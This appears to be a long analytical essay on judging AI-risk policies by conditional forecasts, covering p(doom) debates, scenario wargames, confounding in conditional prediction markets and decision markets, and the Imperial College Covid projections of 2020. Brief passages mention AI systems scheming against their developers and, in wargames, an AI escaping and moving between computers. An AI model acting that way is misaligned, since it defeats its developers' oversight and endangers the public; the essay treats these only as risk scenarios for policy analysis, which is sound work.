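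Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compare plans without estimating the risk of each. Their report sets out four scenarios and the conditions each would need to end well, and they prefer the one they call "Off Switch and Halt". According to *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, this plan depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways to succeed. But a plan with fewer conditions isn't necessarily more likely to have them all met. Three independent conditions that are each 90% likely have a 73% chance of all being met, while a single condition may have only a 10% chance.

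### Yudkowsky's question about the minimum policy

Yudkowsky proposes asking what minimum policy would prevent extinction, instead of asking for p(doom). In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he also argues that most people lack the training to give a meaningful probability. In practice, he says, the number serves as a personal label, like "some sort of weird astrological sign", and gets in the way of thinking about the facts.

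One reader who answered the question believes that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI and that nobody could control it. If human-level AI needs models many times larger than today's, this reader thinks the minimum policy that would be enough is a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. If it needs only a few published ideas and a training run costing less than $50 million, the reader thinks perhaps no policy would be enough. A single estimate of "90%" would not show that the reader's hopes depend on how expensive human-level AI is to develop.

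Policies can also be easier to agree on than beliefs. Another reader describes a fruitless argument about the value of free speech that ended quickly once the two people discussed particular rules for social media.

The question doesn't specify whose policy it means. It is also limited to a single policy, although the best realistic hope may be to combine several measures that are each too weak alone. Defenders reply that a package of measures is also a policy. That answers the logical objection, but the question could still draw attention to dramatic actions and away from modest ones.

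The sharpest disagreement is over whether the question should state how much risk a policy may leave. A defender calls that demand pedantic, because someone who asks what it would take to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that a new hinge will work. A critic replies that predicting the future is much harder than fixing a door. Nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for the next 50 years, but people could have had a useful discussion about which policies would best support peace, and how.

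One proposed threshold is an AI risk no higher than the background risk of nuclear war, which must itself be forecast. Greenblatt's 7% estimate for Plan A exceeds both the experts' 5% and the superforecasters' 1% from the nuclear survey, and a takeover could be far worse than the nuclear catastrophe they were forecasting.

A commenter makes the best case for keeping probabilities, and wants estimates of takeover risk that assume both how AI systems go wrong and what people do about it. For example, an estimate might assume that the systems are scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers, and that a responsible company has a three-year lead. The commenter uses these estimates to decide whether to work on futures that look like Plan A or Plan D. Yudkowsky's question doesn't help with that choice, because someone who thinks only Plan A would be sufficient still needs to know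 what to do if Plan A doesn't happen.

### An early attempt to forecast particular policies

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in AI development, held a two-day workshop to identify the policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI. About 20 experts and professional forecasters took part. The organisers described four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how fast AI had advanced and in whether laboratories and countries cooperated or competed. Participants looked for developments that would make one of these worlds more likely, matched them with possible American policies and agreements between laboratories, and forecast the results.

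Forecasters estimated the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, with and without hardware policies. A developer would count if it had trained a model using at least about a tenth of the computing power used to train the first transformative AI system. The median forecasts were 51% and 68%, and the lower one is presumably the forecast with the policies.

Those figures are weak evidence. Each question had five or six forecasters on average, so one or two of them changing their minds could have moved the median a long way. Will Aldred, who wrote the report, warns that the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience".

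The larger problem is that the number of developers doesn't measure risk. Fewer developers would agree on a pause more easily, so a fall from 68% to 51% might be progress. But a monopoly on powerful AI could end in dictatorship, which is why governments in *AI 2040: Plan A* deliberately let more companies catch up. To know whether the hardware policies help, a forecaster would also need to estimate the risk of catastrophe with few developers and with many.

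One group wrote a story about how a lasting pause might happen. Terrorists use an AI system to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads the United States to seek a treaty against very large training runs. China resists at first, but complies because its access to AI chips depends on joining. In the story, China is at least five years behind and has never trained a model as good as GPT-4. By 2026, Kokotajlo was describing an American lead so small that a few months of caution would use it up. A forecast of what a treaty would achieve with China five years behind may be of little use if the gap is only months.

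### When the plan depends on the political will

Greenblatt's estimates are closer to scenario forecasts than to policy forecasts, because the plans are defined by how much political will exists, which a government can't simply adopt. Adding more forecasters wouldn't fix this. A world with enough political will for ten years of international cooperation would probably also have more capable regulators, more careful companies and more money for safety than a world in which almost nobody tries. Some of that would lower the risk even without a treaty, so the gap between 75% and 7% can't all be attributed to signing one.

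*AI 2040* assumes that America has the will to carry out the plan. Alexander explains that America has extra foresight in the scenario and makes only good choices, while other countries act in their own interests as usual. Kokotajlo, too, expects researchers to solve alignment "if we do Plan A really well". If the 15% estimate assumes this level of commitment and skill, a distracted government that signed the same text should expect a higher risk.

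Political will can also distort the comparison in the other direction. Besides the ten games that began with a deal, the AI Futures Project has run about 90 in which the players start a few months before AI takes over AI research and choose their own actions. In three or four of these, the world shut down most AI development and set up something similar to Plan A because an AI system had already escaped and was moving between sets of computers. Someone who compared games with and without a deal could wrongly conclude that deals are dangerous, when in these games the danger led to the deal. The section on prediction markets gives a numerical example of this kind of error.

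The ten games that began with a deal come closer to testing the plan itself, because the organisers imposed the deal instead of waiting for players to choose it. These games went much better on average. But the organisers also told players that both governments already wanted such a deal, so the games assumed political will as well as the plan. And since the person playing the AI systems decides whether they are aligned, the outcomes partly reflect that person's opinion about the risk.

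A government with the will to act might not choose Plan A. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a government frightened enough to make a deal with China would be more likely to take over the AI companies instead. American presidents have legal powers that might allow this, and in an election a simple promise to seize the companies would beat a complicated one. The scenario doesn't include this possibility. If the reader is right, some of the probability that forecasters give to Plan A belongs to a future in which the government seizes the companies, and nobody on the team has estimated the risk in that future.

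Smaller policy steps would be better conditions for a forecast. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, partly because China would take the offer more seriously. One of his proposals would require AI companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and at most 20% for research. Forecasters could estimate the risk of takeover with and without that rule, assuming the same Congress and the same public mood in both cases.

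## Prediction markets that condition on a decision

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract trades at 30 cents, the traders together put the event's probability at about 30%, because anyone who thinks it more likely can expect to profit by buying. A conditional market works the same way, except that the organiser cancels the trades and returns everyone's money if a stated condition isn't met, so traders need to consider only futures where it is met. A pair of these markets, one conditional on a government adopting a policy and the other on it not doing so, would give two forecasts of catastrophe risk that people had backed with money.

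The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1999 for using these pairs to choose policies. One example in his 2002 talk *Conditional Markets* is the decision whether to move American troops, with war as the outcome. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the troops move costs 50 cents, and one that pays $1 if they move and war follows costs 10 cents. The implied probability of war if the troops move is 10/50, or 20%, which a president could compare with the probability if they stay.

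Hanson's *Futarchy* proposes a form of government, also called futarchy, in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law when betting prices clearly implied higher welfare with it than without it. Hanson points out that betting odds have beaten racetrack experts and that markets have beaten Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. But futarchy would use betting prices to decide which proposals become law, while racetrack odds are not used to choose the winner.

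### How correct prices can favour the wrong policy

Suppose a government might pause AI development. The danger from AI is either high or low, with equal probability, and traders don't know which. The government has some idea from its own tests of AI models, so it is more likely to pause if the danger is high.

| | Danger is high | Danger is low |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the government pauses | 80% | 20% |
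| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 40% | 4% |

A pause halves the risk in both columns. The conditional forecasts nevertheless make it look harmful:

1. The government pauses in half of all futures (½ × 80% + ½ × 20%).
2. Among the futures with a pause, the danger is high in 80% (40% / 50%). The risk given a pause is therefore 80% × 20% + 20% × 2% = 16.4%.
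3. Among the futures without a pause, the danger is high in only 20% (10% / 50%). The risk given no pause is therefore 20% × 40% + 80% × 4% = 11.2%.

Contracts on a catastrophe would trade at 16.4 cents in the first market and 11.2 cents in the second. No trader could profit by betting against these prices, because each matches the probability of catastrophe in the futures where that market's bets count.

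To find the causal effect of a pause, keep the danger at fifty-fifty and impose each choice in turn:

Risk if someone imposes a pause = ½ × 20% + ½ × 2% = 11%

Risk if someone rules a pause out = ½ × 40% + ½ × 4% = 22%

A decision-maker who chose the option with the lower price would reject the pause and accept a 22% risk instead of 11%. A government that ignored the market and acted on its own tests would be safer, with an overall risk of 13.8%, the average of 16.4% and 11.2%.

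Statisticians call this confounding. A third factor, here the level of danger, affects both the decision and the outcome, so the two would be correlated even if the decision had no effect on the outcome.

The prices become less accurate as the government gets better at judging the danger. Let *a* be the chance that it pauses when the danger is high, and 1 − *a* the chance that it pauses when the danger is low. The price with a pause is 2% + 18% × *a*, and the price without one is 40% − 36% × *a*. At *a* = 50%, a pause is no evidence about the danger, and the prices are the correct 11% and 22%. At 60% they are 12.8% and 18.4%, so a pause still looks better, but by less than it should. The prices are equal at about 70%, and above that a pause looks worse even though it lowers the risk.

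Hanson has discussed this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, since 1999. His *Decision Selection Bias* uses the example of a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, where the bias reverses the market's advice, and then argues that such reversals are rare across the range of possible correlations. They may well be rare for companies. With AI, however, the correlation that causes the problem arises when a government pauses because the danger is high, which is what people should hope a government would do.

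### Letting the prices decide

The best-known case against reading these prices as estimates of a decision's effects is *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), by the blogger Dynomight. It uses a play-money market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The implied probability was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have expected a no-fly zone to lead to clashes between NATO and Russian planes. But declaring one would also have been evidence that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to send tanks as well. Either belief could have produced the same two prices.

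Others had made the general argument before. Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) uses the example of an American election and the threat of a North Korean nuclear attack. A later post by philh, *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* (2024), states the decision-maker's question as "if I make thing happen, will other-thing happen?" The prices instead estimate how likely the other thing is in worlds where the first thing happens.

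One natural response is to require the government to follow the prices instead of its private judgement. This works in the pause example, at least if every trader is honest. The choice no longer depends on the secret tests, so the prices move to 11% and 22% and the pause goes ahead.

Prediction markets that condition on a decision don't always favour the better option. Dynomight's post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) describes a market on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the more expensive contracts when trading closes, pays $1 on each of those contracts if it lands heads, and refunds all trades on the other coin. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a sensible trader will pay more for coin B, because they profit if other people discover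 that B always lands heads and get a refund if its price collapses after people discover that it always lands tails.

A user of Manifold, the play-money forecasting platform, set up this market, and the price of coin B rose to around 90%. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the example is too artificial to discredit futarchy, much as the existence of gerrymandering doesn't discredit elections. Real policies rarely come with exact odds and a secret that the organiser will reveal before trading closes.

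Changing the payouts can't solve the problem in general. Dynomight proves this for any market that refunds bets when the price ends below some threshold. Two traders may agree about everything that would happen if the bets counted, but disagree about what would happen if the organiser cancelled them. They expect the same payout from any contract, so they will bid the same amount even though they disagree about how good the option is.

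A reader of the post replied that the distortion should fade as an option comes close to being chosen. In a market on cancer treatments, traders might buy contracts on amputating the patient's leg, because they will get a refund unless a scan shows that amputation is the right treatment. But if amputation were about to be chosen, traders who thought it a bad idea would sell. If this is right, the prices may still identify the best option, though the price of an unlikely option is not a reliable estimate of its effect.

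### Why honest forecasts need some randomness

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem by asking how to pay experts for their forecasts. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm considered a decision-maker who always takes the action with the best forecast. As Chen, Kash and colleagues recount in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), such a decision-maker can pay a single expert in a way that gives the expert an incentive to reveal the best action. In a market of several experts, however, no scoring rule always makes an honest forecast the most profitable.

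Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows that the true chances are 70% for A and 80% for B. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B, cancels the bets on A and pays the expert nothing. The expert earns more by lowering the market's estimate for B below 70%, so that the manager hires A and pays for the improved forecast of A's chance.

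An AI company could block the pause in a similar way. If the government has promised to follow the prices, the company can buy contracts on a catastrophe given a pause until their price rises from 11 cents to above 22. The government then rejects the pause and the company gets all its money back, so it can lose money only if the pause goes ahead. Traders who sell to the company earn something only if they push the price back down before the government decides.

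Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can always reward honest forecasts only if every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the final prices. If there is no chance of an action, nobody will ever check the forecasts about it, so an expert loses nothing by lying. Their solution divides each payment by the probability of the action that the decision-maker takes:

Payment = ordinary score for the forecast / P(action)

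If an action with a 1% chance of being chosen is chosen, the organiser pays experts 100 times the ordinary score. Since 1% × 100 = 1, experts expect to earn as much from a good forecast about an unlikely action as from one about a likely action, so they have no reason to steer the decision. But the organiser's largest possible loss grows without limit as the chance of any action approaches zero.

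The 2011 design asks experts for whole probability distributions, which is awkward for ordinary traders. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a market through tradable contracts instead, with the same expected payoff. The decision-maker must still leave some of the choice to chance.

Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker is free to act on the prices. On 20, the bets count and a coin flip determines the decision. In the pause example, this gives the correct risks of 11% and 22%. If the government would otherwise always pause, it also creates a 2.5% chance that the coin rules the pause out, which adds 2.5% × 11, or 0.275 percentage points, to the risk of catastrophe. The government would be accepting about a one in 360 chance of an extra catastrophe in exchange for accurate estimates.

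Traders also have little reason to correct a wrong price when the bet rarely counts. Suppose the contract on a catastrophe without a pause trades at 11 cents, half its proper value, and the die roll is a year away. A buyer gains 11 cents on average if the bet counts, but it counts only 2.5% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.275 cents. Putting the 11 cents in a savings account at 4% would earn 0.44 cents.

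Hanson proposes a less demanding version, in which the government randomly rejects 5% of the policies it would otherwise have adopted. A reader of *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the bets would have to count only when the rejection was random, and in the pause example they would. If the market without a pause also includes cases where the government chose not to pause, its price rises only from 11.2% to 12.2%, and the pause still looks harmful. If it includes only random rejections, it covers the same dangerous futures as the market with a pause, and the prices are 32.8% without a pause and 16.4% with one. These prices correctly show that a pause halves the risk, though only for governments already inclined to pause.

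### Remedies for a choice nobody would leave to chance

Legislatures are unlikely to decide at random whether to impose an AI pause. Chen and colleagues concede that even a manager hiring a developer could not credibly promise to choose at random, and Dynomight hopes that NATO never randomises a decision about a no-fly zone. A workable market for decisions this large would have to remove the confounding in another way.

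In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson agrees that the coin B prices are badly biased, and attributes the bias to new information that appears after traders set prices but before the decision. He recommends announcing the time of the decision just before it comes, so that nothing new can arrive after the last trades. This would help with coin B but not with the pause, because the government already has its test results while people are trading, so the prices would stay at 16.4% and 11.2%.

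To deal with hidden information, Hanson would let people who know what the government knows trade in the market. If the danger were high, officials would buy until the prices reached 20% with a pause and 40% without one. If it were low, they would sell until the prices reached 2% and 4%. The pause would look safer in both cases. But officials would be profiting from secret tests and a decision they could influence, and rival countries could infer the test results from the prices. Hanson also suggests giving traders the information directly. A government that published its test results would get the same benefit without inviting officials to bet, and the public would have the results even if the market failed.

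When the date of a decision is unknown, Hanson proposes holding a market before each possible date, with "decide later" as one of the options. But if the decision is whether to pause AI development, companies would keep developing AI during the wait, so choosing to decide later amounts to choosing no pause for now. To price "decide later", traders would also have to guess what the government would do at every later date.

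Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (January 2026) proposes a second pair of markets, in which people bet today on what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. In his example, striking oil would help both the economy and the Republicans' chances in an election. The Democrats' policies would add three points more to growth than the Republicans' would, with or without the oil, but ordinary conditional markets show only a 1.4-point difference. By election eve everyone knows about the oil, so bets on those later prices show the full three-point difference.

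In the pause example, this works perfectly if the level of danger becomes public by the eve of the decision. The expected price is then ½ × 20% + ½ × 2% = 11% with a pause and 22% without one. If only the officials know the level of danger, the eve-of-decision prices will still be 16.4% with a pause and 11.2% without one, and the second pair of markets will predict those prices. Alexander acknowledges that hidden factors like this remain a problem.

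Some decisions may be close to random without anyone deliberately randomising them. Hanson has suggested election markets in which bets count only if the vote is very close, since luck then largely decides the winner. A market on a treaty to pause AI could similarly count bets only if the treaty passed or failed by one vote. But a pause that barely passed might not last, so its effect could differ from that of a pause with a large majority behind it. Almost all the bets would also be refunded.

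Traders could also bet separately on futures with high and low danger, the method described earlier for holding public mood fixed. The prices would then be 20% against 40% if the danger is high, and 2% against 4% if it is low. The organiser would need an agreed way to check afterwards whether the danger had been high or low, but none exists for AI.

Publishing the evidence before trading seems the most practical of these remedies, because it requires the least from the government and Alexander's second pair of markets depends on it anyway.

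### Nobody collects on extinction

All these remedies assume that traders want to win their bets. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out will never pay anyone. If a contract instead pays $1 if humanity survives, optimists and pessimists would both pay close to $1 for it, leaving interest aside. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance of extinction by 2100 and can buy the survival contract for 90 cents. By the trader's own estimate, the contract returns only 70 cents on average. But the trader loses money only in futures where they have no use for it, and makes a profit of 10 cents in every other future.

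The market would therefore show almost no risk of extinction, whatever the traders believed. It would show this both with a pause and without one, so a government could not use it to compare the risk under the two policies.

Paying the pessimist in advance partly solves this. An optimist could give the pessimist $100 today in return for $200 in 2050 if people are still around, and the pessimist could spend the money now. With a conditional bet, the pessimist must return the $100 if the government chooses the other policy, and so can't safely spend it until the government decides. That is tolerable if the vote is next month, but not if a treaty might come at any time in the next 15 years. The optimist also risks not being repaid, because a pessimist who expects the world to end has little reason to save for 2050.

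Long horizons are a problem even when someone will be alive to collect. At 4% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in 2100 is worth about five and a half cents today. The Manifold article makes the same objection to refundable bets that run for years, since traders could earn interest elsewhere. An organiser could invest the stakes and pass on the returns, but traders would still wait decades to learn whether they were right. Alexander's second pair of markets would settle much sooner, because it pays out based on a price. But if the extinction prices are close to zero for the reason above, traders in the second pair would only be predicting a number close to zero.

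Hanson's proposed first test avoids these problems. In notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2014), a large American funder, he suggested markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves within the next quarter. Everyone can see whether a chief executive has left, and the share price responds fairly quickly. He guessed that starting these markets would cost about $1 million.

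For AI, traders could bet on a disaster smaller than extinction, such as an accident that kills a million people. Survivors could collect their winnings, and the bets might be settled sooner. But a policy could prevent accidents without doing much to prevent a deliberate takeover by AI systems, so someone would still have to judge its effect on extinction risk separately.

### Conditional questions on Manifold and Metaculus

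Prediction markets have grown very large, but they still lack questions like these. According to *Mantic Monday*, monthly trading had risen from millions to billions of dollars by January 2026, but sport made up 81% of it on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, the two leading real-money platforms. Alexander wanted to know, among other things, whether selling American chips to China would help China win the AI race. He suggests that such questions are missing from the large platforms because they are conditional, hard to settle or too long-term. Polymarket had markets on which company would lead in AI, but none extended beyond the middle of 2026.

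Manifold and Metaculus host questions about the more distant future, but traders on Manifold use play money and forecasters on Metaculus earn points for accuracy. Points don't solve the extinction problem, because forecasts can be scored only if people survive, so someone who always forecasts survival will never be scored as wrong.

Few people trade on the most relevant questions. The Manifold market on extinction after certain AI incidents, described in the section on conditional trees, had two traders. A commenter under *How I learned to stop trusting prediction markets and love* points out that anyone can make conditional prices on a play-money platform very wrong at little cost, and that this is no reason to distrust markets in general. Another commenter proposes letting people stake the same money on every branch at once, since only one branch's bets can count. That would free some of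 the money that refundable bets tie up.

Forecasters on the Metaculus question about the world's response to an AI disaster may have to wait until 2050 to learn whether their forecasts count. No government would choose such a disaster, so the forecasts can serve as a warning but don't help governments compare options. The conditional-tree study included a question about a policy, compute restrictions, but did not ask how that policy would affect the risk.

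Manifold has also used market prices to make a decision. A user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against the platform, choosing each move before trading opened. Other users bet on whether Manifold would win the series given each possible reply, and Manifold played the move with the highest price. Manifold won 4–3, even though Tumbles could trade early in each round. A player choosing at random would win such a series half the time, so the result is weak evidence that the method works. The rules satisfied Hanson's main condition, since prices determined the move as soon as trading closed.

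Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, provided that people treat the prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically. Surveys have an advantage for policy questions because the organisers can ask directly for the causal effect, as they did in the nuclear study, whereas a bet can be settled only by what happens after the policy a government chose. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute also thinks that markets are a poor way to collect causal forecasts. The weakness of surveys is that participants are not rewarded or penalised for the accuracy of their causal estimates.

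## The Imperial College projections of March 2020

A computer model of an epidemic avoids the confounding that can reverse the prices in conditional markets. The modeller imposes each policy on the same simulated population, so the choice of policy is not evidence of how dangerous the disease is. The results still depend on assumptions about the disease and how people respond to rules.

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, projected deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain and the United States under different government policies. Imperial College London published the paper, best known as Report 9, on 16 March 2020, a week before the UK's first lockdown. Its results are policy forecasts, although they are numbers of deaths rather than probabilities.

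### From contacts to deaths

The Imperial team adapted an earlier simulation of influenza pandemics. It works in four steps:

1. The model gives each simulated person a household and, where it applies, a school or workplace, using census figures and data on commuting.
2. Infected people pass the virus on through their contacts, about a third of the time at home, a third at school or work and a third elsewhere. At the start, each infects 2.4 others on average.
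3. The model works out how many infected people of each age need hospital care and how many die. Overall, 4.4% go to hospital, 30% of those need intensive care, and half of the patients in intensive care die. With deaths elsewhere included, the virus kills 0.9% of the people it infects.
4. A policy changes the contacts. If the government asks people with symptoms to isolate, for example, the model assumes that 70% of households comply, and that the sick person then has 75% fewer contacts outside the home for a week.

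With no measures, 81% of the population would catch the virus. As a rough check, 65 million people × 81% infected × a 0.9% fatality rate gives about 474,000 deaths, close to the model's 510,000.

### The branches for Great Britain

Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies with doing nothing. Mitigation slows the epidemic but lets it run until enough people are immune. Suppression aims to bring the number of people each case infects below one, so that the epidemic shrinks.

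| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 | More than 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: people with symptoms isolate, their households quarantine, and over-70s keep their distance, mostly for three months | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolation and quarantine, plus distancing by everyone and closed schools and universities whenever cases are high | 8,700–39,000 over two years | Within capacity |

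For the United States, the team projected 2.2 million deaths with no measures and 1.1 to 1.2 million with mitigation. These figures exclude the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals had to turn patients away.

The range for suppression depends on when the government acts. In these simulations, distancing and closures start when intensive care units diagnose a certain number of new cases in a week, and stop when the number falls to a quarter of that trigger.

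| Weekly intensive care cases that trigger the measures | Deaths with all four measures | Deaths without household quarantine | Deaths with schools open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| 100 | 13,000 | 19,000 | 87,000 |
| 200 | 24,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| 400 | 39,000 | 53,000 | 98,000 |

A minister could use this table to see the effect of delay. With all four measures, waiting for 400 cases instead of 60 leads to about 30,000 more deaths and reduces the time distancing is in force only from 78% to 71%.

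Under mitigation, by contrast, stricter rules could lead to more deaths. Three months of isolation and household quarantine would reduce total deaths by 31%, but if the whole population also practiced distancing, the reduction would be only 13 to 19%. Fewer people would catch the virus during those three months, so more would still be susceptible when the rules ended and a second wave arrived. Mitigation would therefore work best around the peak of the epidemic, while suppression would work best early.

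### What ministers did before and after publication

Two weeks earlier, on 2 March, the government's committee of epidemic modellers had warned of more than 500,000 deaths, according to a report by the journalists Grey and MacAskill. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on political decisions in November 2025. In a statement on those findings, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, concludes that all four UK governments also knew of a "reasonable worst case" in which up to 80% of people would catch the virus, yet failed to act with urgency.

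The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had advised holding back restrictions until nearer the peak. That advice suits mitigation, but it also reflected a fear that the public would tire of the rules. The Covid Inquiry found that this idea had no basis in behavioural science. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), which reprints the Inquiry's executive summary, dates the turning point to Friday 13 March. By then SAGE had concluded that there were several times as many cases as it had thought, and modelling indicated that the epidemic would overwhelm hospitals even with self-isolation and social distancing.

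Downing Street changed its plan that weekend. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes a whiteboard from the prime minister's office with a projection that more than 100,000 people would die in hospital corridors if the virus spread unchecked. On 15 March, Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, wrote that the chief scientific adviser supported a "Plan B" to prevent the collapse of the health service. On 16 March, Report 9 came out and the government advised people to avoid non-essential contact.

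So publication didn't cause the change of plan, though the research behind it may have helped. Ferguson sat on the government's advisory committees, and the Inquiry's evidence includes an Imperial paper dated 6 March, *Timing and triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions to reduce Covid-19 mortality* (2020). But researchers at the other main modelling centre, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, also advised the government. *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* (2020) therefore gives Imperial too much credit by stating that the government based its decisions on the Imperial team's modelling.

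No one can fully separate the model from events in hospitals, either. Ferguson and colleagues write that it was only "in the last few days" that they had ruled out mitigation for the UK. They had doubled their estimate of the demand for intensive care, based on experience in Italy and the UK, and the health service had become more certain of how many beds it could provide. On the published figures, even half that demand would have been about four times capacity, so the Italian data probably wouldn't have changed their minds without the firmer numbers on beds. Italy also influenced ministers directly, and in March 2026 BBC News described them as "haunted" by the chaos in Italian hospitals.

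Report 9 didn't model the stay-at-home order of 23 March. Ferguson and colleagues mention a complete lockdown, which would also stop people going to work, only as a step beyond their four measures. By 20 March the government had introduced something close to those four measures, mostly as advice. It went further because SAGE estimated that cases were doubling every three to four days and that London's intensive care units would be full within ten days. London's mayor had also warned the prime minister that people were ignoring the advice.

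### Judging a forecast whose condition never came about

The figure of 510,000 often reached the public without the condition it depended on. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* (2023) recounts that the *Daily Telegraph*, covering the projections the day after publication, described a "jaw-dropping" press briefing and "terrifying" data. Critics of the lockdowns later called the number a failed prediction because nothing like it happened.

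A forecast is self-defeating if people's response to it stops it from coming true. "Half a million people will die" could be self-defeating, but it can't be once "if nobody does anything" is added, because when people act, the condition isn't met and the outcome doesn't test the forecast. Counting the conditional forecast as a failure would penalise forecasters whenever a warning worked. Readers have made the same mistake with the highest-emissions scenario in climate research.

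Scholarly papers have misstated the condition too. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* (2021) describes the 510,000 as deaths that would occur by mid-April without suppression. In Report 9, the total covers the whole epidemic. Hospitals run out of intensive care beds in April, but daily deaths peak only after about three months. The projection without suppression was also lower, at 250,000, if the government chose mitigation.

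But modellers can't answer every criticism by saying that their forecast was conditional. If they had projected five million deaths without measures, the lockdown would have made that figure just as hard to refute. People can still test such a forecast by checking its projection for the policy that was adopted and the assumptions that all its projections share.

Of the policies the Imperial team modelled, suppression was the closest to what happened. The Inquiry's executive summary attributes 23,000 deaths in England to a week's delay. That is 48% of first-wave deaths, which implies about 48,000 deaths there by 1 July 2020. With all four measures and its main assumption about how fast the virus spread, the Imperial team had projected at most 39,000 deaths for the whole of Great Britain over two years. So the forecast was too low for the scenario that can be checked. The comparison is loose,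 since the government didn't follow the model's triggers, but it counts against the charge that the model was alarmist. The forecast was probably too low partly because the team assumed infections were initially doubling every five days, slower than SAGE's later estimate of three to four.

The forecast was more accurate in predicting that infections would rise again after the government relaxed its rules. England lifted most of them on 4 July and entered a second lockdown on 5 November. The team expected a vaccine to take at least 12 to 18 months, but the UK began vaccinating after nine, which shortened the time suppression was needed.

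The UK's toll of almost 227,000 Covid deaths by May 2023 can't show whether the projections were right, although it is close to the 250,000 projected for mitigation. That projection was for a single epidemic with three months of mild measures and no vaccine, whereas the actual deaths occurred over three years with several lockdowns, new variants and mass vaccination.

The Inquiry made a similar mistake with its own estimate. Its executive summary stated that modelling had "established" that locking down a week earlier would have prevented the 23,000 deaths, and BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported the number as a plain consequence of the delay. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to that certainty in *Presentation of modelling in the module 2 report*. It had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both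 the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 is an estimate for a different policy from the one the Inquiry described. Connah (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, replied for the Inquiry that "established" was too definitive, but stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week too late.

### Behaviour, costs and missing options

The no-measures branch assumes that people would carry on as normal while hundreds of thousands died. Ferguson and colleagues call this unlikely and warn that people would probably change their behaviour without orders. But they offered no branch in which people do so, which is the baseline a government needs to measure what its policy adds. If voluntary changes would have halved the deaths to 255,000, and suppression would have reduced them to 24,000, the policy would save 231,000 lives rather than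 the 486,000 implied by the no-measures branch.

The figures also look more precise than they are. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (2020) uses Report 9 to illustrate "incredible certitude" in epidemic modelling. The Imperial team's range for the share of infected people who would die was 0.4 to 1.4%. If deaths rise and fall in proportion, that range implies between about 230,000 and 790,000 deaths, but the figure that circulated was 510,000.

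Critics couldn't at first inspect the program either, because the report didn't include the code. Imperial later released it. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files that reproduce the main results and have an independent certificate of reproducibility. This answers the suspicion that nobody could repeat the calculations, but it doesn't show that the program's assumptions were sound.

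The omission of costs is harder to defend. Ferguson and colleagues state that they did not consider the ethics or economics of either strategy, and they warn that the social and economic effects of suppression would be "profound". Yet they also call suppression "the only viable strategy". That is partly a judgement about what a society can bear, which their model did not include. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites economists who found that the costs of lockdowns far exceeded any plausible benefit, and criticises the Inquiry for leaving such studies out. The estimated benefit depends heavily on what people would have done voluntarily, so the lack of a projection for voluntary behaviour affects this comparison too.

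Ministers could have asked someone else to estimate the harm a lockdown would do. Hallett (2025) explains in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that SAGE gives only scientific advice and doesn't make policy. Hallett also finds that none of the four governments looked closely enough at how a lockdown would affect schooling, jobs and vulnerable people. Ministers therefore had detailed projections of deaths under each policy but little information about these other effects.

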